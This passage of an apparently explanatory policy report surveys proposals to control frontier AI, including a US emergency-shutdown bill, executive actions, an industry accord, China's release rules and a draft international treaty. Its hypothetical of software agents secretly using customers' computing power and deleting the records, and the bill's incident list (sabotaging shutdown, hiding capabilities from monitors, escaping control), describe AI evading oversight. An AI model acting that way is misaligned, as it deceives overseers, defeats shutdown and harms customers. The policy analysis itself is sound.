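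For the fifth principle, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. A cap is cruder, but an inspector can count chips and hours without judging whether a company's safety work is good enough.

### Emergency shutdown

The most detailed proposal for emergency powers is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (H.R. 9917). The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It covers a company that meets all three of these conditions:

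- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices.
- It makes the system available to others, for example through a website or a programming interface.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security, through the head of its cybersecurity agency, would update the definitions every year.

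Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut it down completely. A company that publishes its model's parameters couldn't fully comply, because it can't shut down other people's copies. The bill requires the department to consider how companies make parameters available when it updates the definitions, so the department could exempt open-weight models or leave their developers with a duty they can't fulfil.

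Four kinds of incident would allow the government to step in:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

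Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security decides whether an incident has occurred, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The bill gives only homeland security the power to order a shutdown, although Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* describes all three as gaining it. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The bill also asks the department to consider a graduated set of measures for companies to have ready, starting with slowing a system down or disabling one capability and ending with shutdown. A company could also switch its customers to a backup or an earlier version.

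The bill might not have covered either of the events that its sponsors cite. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, mentions the Hugging Face breach and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department took offline under export law. But the bill excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a cybersecurity test. The government could argue that the test was no longer structured once the models reached the open internet, though OpenAI would probably disagree. The Anthropic case was about what the models could do, and the bill doesn't count a dangerous ability as an incident. Both gaps would be fairly easy to close.

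### One incident, step by step

A hypothetical company earns $20 billion a year from an AI model, mostly by selling agents that write software. Its engineers discover that some of the agents have been using customers' spare computing power for tasks nobody assigned and deleting the records. This counts as an incident in two ways, even though no one has been hurt, because the agents hid their actions from a monitoring mechanism and pursued an unintended goal.

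The company reports the incident on the last permitted day, and the government acts the day after.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company discovers the incident |
| 15 | Its deadline for reporting to Homeland Security |
| 16 | After consulting the other two officials, the secretary orders the company to suspend the agents but lets it keep its chatbot running |
| 18 | The company's deadline for asking the secretary to reconsider, while the agents stay off |
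| 23 | If the secretary has not replied by now, the answer is no |
| 76 | The company's deadline for asking the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order |

After receiving the order, the company must preserve the model's parameters and activity records, warn customers and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks that it has, inspecting the site if necessary, and the secretary reports to Congress.

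Fifteen days is a long time to leave such agents running. The department could act sooner if it heard about them from a customer, but the bill would be stronger with a shorter deadline, such as New York's 72 hours.

The fines are also too low for the largest companies. After a hearing, the regulator could fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring the order, compared with a maximum of $2 million for other violations. But this company earns about $55 million a day, so if the order had shut down the whole model, obeying it would have cost more in lost sales than the fine for disobeying, before counting the savings on electricity and chips. The same is true of any company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the model. The attorney general's power to go to court is a more serious threat, because a judge could order the company to comply and hold its executives in contempt if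 they refused.

The bill doesn't specify how long an order lasts or what the company must prove before it can switch the agents back on. That could leave the company waiting indefinitely, and it adds to fears that a government might misuse the power.

The order would do little to slow AI development overall. The company could start training its next model on day 17, and its competitors would not have to stop anything. An order to shut the model down would have more effect, because the company's own researchers could no longer use it, but the bill is meant for emergencies involving a single system, not for limiting the pace of the industry.

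### Which models should a law cover?

Many of these laws and bills use training compute to decide which models to regulate. This is easy to administer. A developer can work out the figure before training starts, so the rule can apply before the model exists. An inspector can then compare the figure with invoices and electricity use, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous.

But the answer depends heavily on where lawmakers set the threshold. The earlier example of ten thousand chips running for 100 days, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would cost $48 million if renting a chip costs $2 an hour.

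| Law or bill | Test | Does it cover this model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing power worth more than $100 million | No, but it would at $5 per chip-hour |
| Warner's July bill | Dangerous capabilities | Depends on what the model can do |

Compute is a poor proxy for danger, partly because methods keep improving. If they triple what each FLOP achieves every year, as in the earlier example, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is far below the American threshold, and be just as dangerous. A small model trained on the outputs of a larger one can also gain much of its ability with little compute, and a specialised biology model may be dangerous at a size too small for a useful chatbot. Conversely, a very large model may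 be harmless.

A regulator could keep up by lowering the threshold over time, but the FRONTIER Act only lets the under secretary raise it. The bill tells the under secretary to consider more efficient algorithms, even though these are a reason to lower the threshold. Congress would have to pass a new law to do that. The bill does count the compute a developer uses for post-training.

Warner's July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines the models it covers by capability rather than compute. It applies to any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Capability is much closer to what lawmakers care about, but the definition is circular, since someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A sensible compromise would be to give a quick test to every model above a low compute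 threshold, and use the results to decide which need more testing.

Revenue conditions create another gap. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, conditions such as a $500 million minimum are meant to exempt smaller developers, although startups dispute that they do. The conditions also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. A company could spend $5 billion on a superintelligence project and, as long as it had no revenue, fall outside both the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act's rules for large developers.

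### What could pass Congress?

After the summer's incidents, both parties showed some interest in legislation. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But by 29 September, separate talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

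On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. The Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Earlier that month, the Republican John Kennedy had failed to speed up a Senate bill on emergency shutdown (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*). The Senate did not vote on either bill, so these outcomes don't show how many senators support them.

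Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, however, thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate on safety.

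Passing a federal law may mean giving up state laws. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the Senate negotiators' draft would override them too. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to, and Mowshowitz would accept only very narrow exceptions for frontier AI. Three years is a long time to stop states from responding to new dangers, because at METR's latest rate the length of task that AI can complete would double ten times in that period, growing about a thousandfold.

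## What have governments done so far to control the pace?

The Trump administration has no federal law to apply, so it has relied on an executive order, export controls, requests to companies and a voluntary accord. These have held back a few models and added some checks, but none limits how much compute an American company may use for training. China has gone further on release by requiring companies to register a chatbot with the government before offering it to the public, but its release rules don't limit training compute either.

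| Date | Measure | Binding? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2023 | China's registration of public AI services | Yes | Slows release |
| 2 June 2026 | US order on early government access | No | Adds checks and may slow release |
| 12 June to 1 July 2026 | US export controls on two Anthropic models | Yes | Interrupted access after release |
| 26 June 2026 | US pressure to limit GPT-5.6 | Not formally | Slowed release |
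| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | No | Adds checks |

### Early access under the June order

Most of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, is about defending computer systems against AI-assisted hacking. Its third section, which AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme for examining the strongest models early. It works like this:

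1. The agencies build a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model they are still working on.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

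A developer can decline to take part. The test also covers only hacking, although the same programming skill is useful for automating AI research.

If a company did hold back a finished model for 30 days, its customers would be about a month behind its researchers. At METR's latest rate of progress, the customers would have a model with a time horizon of about 22 hours while the researchers had one with a time horizon of about 27 hours. The company might have spent that month on final tests anyway, in which case the scheme would not delay the release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

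Trump had planned to sign a version with the longer period on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. The Decoder reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, had warned him that the reviews could slow AI development. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) cites people familiar with the discussions, who said the reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". The draft was opposed even though the three-month delay was optional and mandatory licensing was ruled out.

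The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had already announced new agreements in early May to evaluate companies' models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Those agreements add checks but don't set a waiting period.

### Nineteen days without two models

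The June order states that nothing in its third section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This statement covers only that section, so the government can still use its powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used such powers ten days later, and Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models.

Under US export controls, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June action as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Americans lost access to the models too, probably because an AI company has no quick way to check every user's nationality.

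The government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before letting them return, according to Fortune (2026), and they were back on 1 July. The ban interrupted the use of models that Anthropic had already trained and released. If it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as deemed-export rules often do, it may also have hindered research for those 19 days as a side effect.

Nobody had agreed in advance what would make a model too dangerous to sell. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) rather than to a formal test. A rule with a known threshold could have led Anthropic to fix the weakness before release. An unexpected ban gives companies a more general reason to be cautious, without identifying what they should fix.

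The legal basis was also shaky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export rules a "strained fit". One problem is that a model's future answers don't exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. The department could instead have tried to classify the models themselves as controlled items, but the category that would have covered their parameters was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

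### How voluntary is a government request?

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration, and warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. The government's request slowed the release, but training had already finished. The limited release resembled the "trusted partners" stage of the June order, although the agencies still had five weeks to finish designing that scheme.

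An October article in Lawfare describes the result as a de facto licensing system, as does *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a formal licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to create one without it.

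These views are compatible. A company may obey a request that it could defeat in court, because a lawsuit takes time and a new model loses its lead within months. A ban can also hurt a company more than giving the government early access, even if the ban is shorter. Early access can last 30 days, while Anthropic's models were gone for 19, but a company can plan for the 30 days and use them for testing. A ban arrives after customers have built products on the model, and nobody knows how long it will last. OpenAI made its decision while watching this happen to its closest competitor.

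Even if "licensing" is the right word, this is licensing of release, and it left both companies free to start training their next models.

On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but refused to publish it. This makes it hard for companies that don't know the rules to plan releases around them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Fortune, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were also unhappy.

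In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the framework to turn it into law. In early November the administration was still refusing to publish it, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework delays AI releases, or by how much.

### Trump's answer to the calls for a slowdown

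In September Amodei and the sponsors of three state AI laws called for a coordinated slowdown. Trump responded by pushing back on calls for new safety rules and saying AI companies should police themselves, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president also said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

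On 29 September Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, and hours later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, not just AI that far exceeds human ability.) In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei, who also signed, told reporters it was only "a start".

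The accord requires no government review before release, which is what Sacks had objected to in May.

### What did the companies promise?

The accord is one page long, plus signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted at length in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Zuckerberg and Huang had argued much the same when they rejected an industry-wide slowdown earlier that month.

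Each company commits to four layers of control. Until December they had no dates attached.

| Layer | What it involves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and preventing it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
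| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assessing whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors receiving reports from the other three layers and making sure the company fixes problems | Reviews in January 2027 |

The first layer applies during training, so it could catch a problem long before release, which is an advantage over the June order. It also directly addresses incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. But the companies promise only to fix the problems they find, and they can keep training while they do.

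The accord lacks several things that a limit on the pace would need. It sets no ceiling on compute or capabilities, requires no waiting period between models, and doesn't identify a danger that would trigger a pause. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether the next model is safe to build, and controls could work as intended but still be too weak. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings.

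Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. It could still acquire some legal force in two indirect ways, though neither would force a company to slow down. If a company included the four layers in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, it would have to follow them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might also have a case against a company that advertised audits it never carried out.

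The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to discuss a common pace, but the agreement doesn't exempt them from antitrust law. The FTC helps to enforce that law, and its chairman and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, head the task force that Trump announced on 4 October, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. If the companies wanted official guidance on what they may agree to, they could ask the FTC chairman.

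The task force first had to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". It adopted its charter in mid-October and agreed the deadlines with the six companies on 3 December. A company faces no penalty for missing them, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews.

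Companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, so the first auditors may start by checking each company against its own rules. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company and OpenAI has promised to follow, so the accord may change more at the other four companies. It adds checks at every company but lets each one decide how fast to train its models.

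### How does China control release?

China has had binding rules on the release of generative AI since 15 August 2023. The Interim Measures, issued that July by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, require a company to pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice this covers most general-purpose chatbots. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until 31 August, after regulators approved it. Some of that five-and-a-half-month wait was probably ordinary product development.

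The final rules, unlike the draft published that April, explicitly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a very large model and use it internally for AI research without registering it, and the American measures have the same gap.

A technical standard published in February 2024 to support the rules indicates what the assessment is for. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. A model could meet these thresholds and still be very good at hacking. The first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values". Matt Sheehan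 of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that information control was a central goal of China's AI rules.

Registration doesn't seem to have slowed the industry as a whole much. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, including 238 added that year, or about 20 a month.

China also promotes rapid adoption of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A national safety framework published the following month discusses the danger of losing control of AI, but companies don't have to follow it. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring of AI risks and state support for AI research.

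Limited access to advanced chips has probably held back Chinese AI training more than any safety rule. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, mainly for national security. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's own Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The policy was meant to help Chinese chipmakers, but it also leaves Chinese developers with less compute for training while domestic chips remain weaker or scarcer than Nvidia's.

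## What would an international agreement forbid, and who would run it?

Neither the United States nor China limits how much compute a company may use for training. An international agreement could bind both, so that neither had to hold back while the other continued. The fullest version is a fifteen-article treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

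### How low is the limit?

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The chips in the earlier training example, which are roughly like Nvidia's H100, each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵). A thousand of them would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 an hour per chip, the largest legal training run would cost about $1.4 million.

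Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times the limit, and the thousand chips would need almost 40 years to complete that run. The largest AI data centre in June 2025 had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and could have reached the limit in under two and a half hours.

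The limit is therefore a large step backwards for new models. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much compute as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve. The technical body that runs the treaty could allow larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

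The draft would still let companies run their existing models. It concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has changed, so an agreement signed today would also need to control what companies do with the models they have. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that it would require more invasive measures.

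### Chips and research

The draft's chip rules cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, owners would have to put every such cluster in a declared facility, where the parties could monitor its use. Owners could keep their chips and rent them out. The threshold is low enough to make cheating slow, since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP even under favourable assumptions. It is also high enough to exempt hobbyists.

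Governments would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The treaty would let them cap yearly production, because a country with a large stock of chips could withdraw and build a dangerous model before others could respond.

The most controversial part is a ban on research. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching this research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or weather forecasting, would remain legal unless it made AI more capable in general.

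Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but a limit on compute wouldn't work for long without such restrictions. If better methods keep tripling what each FLOP achieves every year, a developer could train a model as strong as Grok 4 within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in less than six years. A single discovery could shorten that considerably. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress.

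A research ban would face a serious legal challenge in the United States because the Constitution protects speech. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. The government sued a magazine in 1979 over an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

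### A council of two

An Executive Council would run the treaty, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree before the Council could act. A technical body would handle daily business such as tracking chips and keeping the list of approved training methods. In an emergency, its director-general could change a compute limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

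Other countries could recommend amendments and attend some discussions by invitation, but they would have no vote. An amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it.

Neither the United States nor China would be likely to sign a treaty that let other countries outvote it, but giving each a veto is a major weakness. The Council would have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspicious site and any finding that a member had broken the rules, so either country could block action against itself. The draft compensates by letting every member country gather its own intelligence and, as a last resort, use force.

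### What happens to countries that stay out?

The draft gives countries a strong reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to anyone else. Members could buy chips and use them under supervision. If refusing sales wasn't enough, members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

The halt can't last without some pressure on outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

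A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would first face sanctions. Any member could then take "protective actions", which include sabotaging the country's computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. The member would not need the Council's permission, but it would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the danger had passed. The Council would review the actions afterwards.

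The draft justifies strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That justification is doubtful because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers reject its use against a threat that has not yet materialised. Members would promise not to retaliate for a justified strike, but that promise would not bind countries outside the treaty. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

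### Who decides when the halt is over?

The treaty has no end date, and its articles set no conditions for ending the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A single, globally monitored project carries on development with due caution.

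The Council would presumably judge whether the world had met them, so either power could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Deadlock would end the halt under Finke's proposal, whereas MIRI's draft would prolong it, and this difference may matter more than the wording of any condition.

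A fixed date brings back the overhang problem, because companies could spend the fifth year preparing enormous training runs. Past treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental treaties, or pairs of treaties, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly set rules for a country that wants to leave early.

The two proposals also differ on how quickly a country can leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time and members would need to respond if an outsider did the same. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. MIRI assumes that members would stop an outsider from catching up, by force if necessary, while Finke assumes they might be unable to.

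### Other ways to share the decision

Rival designs put the decision in different hands and offer different things to countries that are behind.

| Design | Who decides | What a country that is behind gets |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China | Supervised use of chips and existing models |
| Inspection agency | A board of governments | Peaceful technology in return for inspections |
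| Joint laboratory | Its member states | A say in the work and a share of the benefits |
| Treaty with an entry threshold | The last countries needed to bring it into force | No duties until the leaders are bound too |
| Mutual deterrence | Any country able to sabotage its rivals | A way to stop the leader |
| Open global investment | Companies and their host government | Profits and shareholder votes |

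In May 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its board of 35 member governments can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't shut down a reactor. Most countries accept inspections because the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

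The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers low. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, while North Korea joined and then left. This is a good record for arms control, but four failures would be far too many for an AI treaty if a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

A joint laboratory would go further by removing competition. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. With no rivals, it could spend as long as it liked on safety. Finke sees the attraction but points out that setting it up would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and that it could become powerful relative to any one member. Scher and colleagues want such a project only at the end of the halt,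 because a joint laboratory wouldn't know how to align superintelligence either.

Many treaties take effect only once enough countries have joined, so a country that signs early is not bound alone. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 countries producing 55 per cent of emissions to join, and entered into force within a year. The 1996 nuclear test ban needs 44 named countries to ratify it and is still not in force, partly because the United States and China never have.

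An AI treaty could take effect once countries with a set share of the world's computing power, rather than its emissions, had joined. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found about 75 per cent of the computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, so a threshold of 90 per cent would require both countries. But the treaty would limit nobody until they joined, and companies would have good reason to hurry before the limits took effect.

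Mutual deterrence needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with missiles. They argue that this threat would keep any country from trying. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" and compare it to nuclear deterrence.

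This gives China a veto over American superintelligence, but gives no such power to countries without good spies and hackers. It also depends on each side knowing when the other is close to superintelligence. That is harder than detecting a nuclear launch, because recursive self-improvement might look like ordinary work at an AI company. MIRI's draft relies on a similar threat, but it at least sets a published limit, so countries would know which training runs could provoke an attack.

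Bostrom takes almost the opposite approach in a 2025 paper on "open global investment". Private companies would build advanced AI under rules set by their host government, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in those companies. A country that bought 1 per cent of a $1 trillion company would pay $10 billion, and its stake would be worth $100 billion if the company grew tenfold. Owning a stake would give the country less reason to sabotage the project or start its own.

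The plan could begin quickly, since it relies on ordinary company law. But it would slow AI development only if the host government chose to do so, and countries too poor to invest would get little. Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the host, which would usually be the United States. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, so China might well doubt that its shares were safe.

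### Where do the talks stand?

Diplomacy has so far fallen well short of these plans. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they will speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence". Neither statement mentions a limit on AI development.

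The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 11 November that a dialogue on AI between the US and China had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune reports in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

The incident channel could still be useful. If an escaped American model broke into Chinese systems, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Scher and colleagues include such channels in the second of six stages toward a full treaty. In the same stage, the two countries would warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits in the third.

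The next step can take weeks or years, as it did during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but they didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and for all countries to have an equal right to develop it. It also objects to technological barriers, an obvious reference to American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in Shanghai. The accompanying plan emphasises shared infrastructure, open-source AI and help for developing countries. These offers are attractive to countries that are behind, but they would spread AI faster rather than slow development at the frontier.

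The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for governments and others, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can set rules, and both exclude military AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the panel's proposed membership, and the United States voted against it.

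The panel could still help prepare an agreement. Governments that don't trust each other's scientists might accept its judgment about how dangerous a kind of model is, as they have often done with the UN's climate panel. But annual reports are slow when the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold in a year.

### Would China join?

China has good reason to want a halt because it is behind. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, a treaty that stops everyone protects China from an American victory.

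MIRI's draft would give China an equal seat on the Council. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, so China could probably buy the American chips that export controls now deny it. A halt on training also wouldn't conflict much with China's "AI Plus" plan, which is mostly about getting people and businesses to use AI.

Some Chinese leaders and scientists take the danger seriously. According to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), Xi said AI must develop under human control. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Hinton and others on managing extreme AI risks.

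The draft's ban on research into better AI chips could be a major obstacle to an agreement. China's chipmakers would have to stop trying to catch up, and the United States could veto any sale of advanced chip-making machines. If the treaty later collapsed, China would be further from making its own chips than if it had never joined. Beijing could reasonably see the ban as export controls that it was being asked to agree to. A fairer version might let China improve its factories to the level Taiwan's have already reached, but this would make the halt easier to break.

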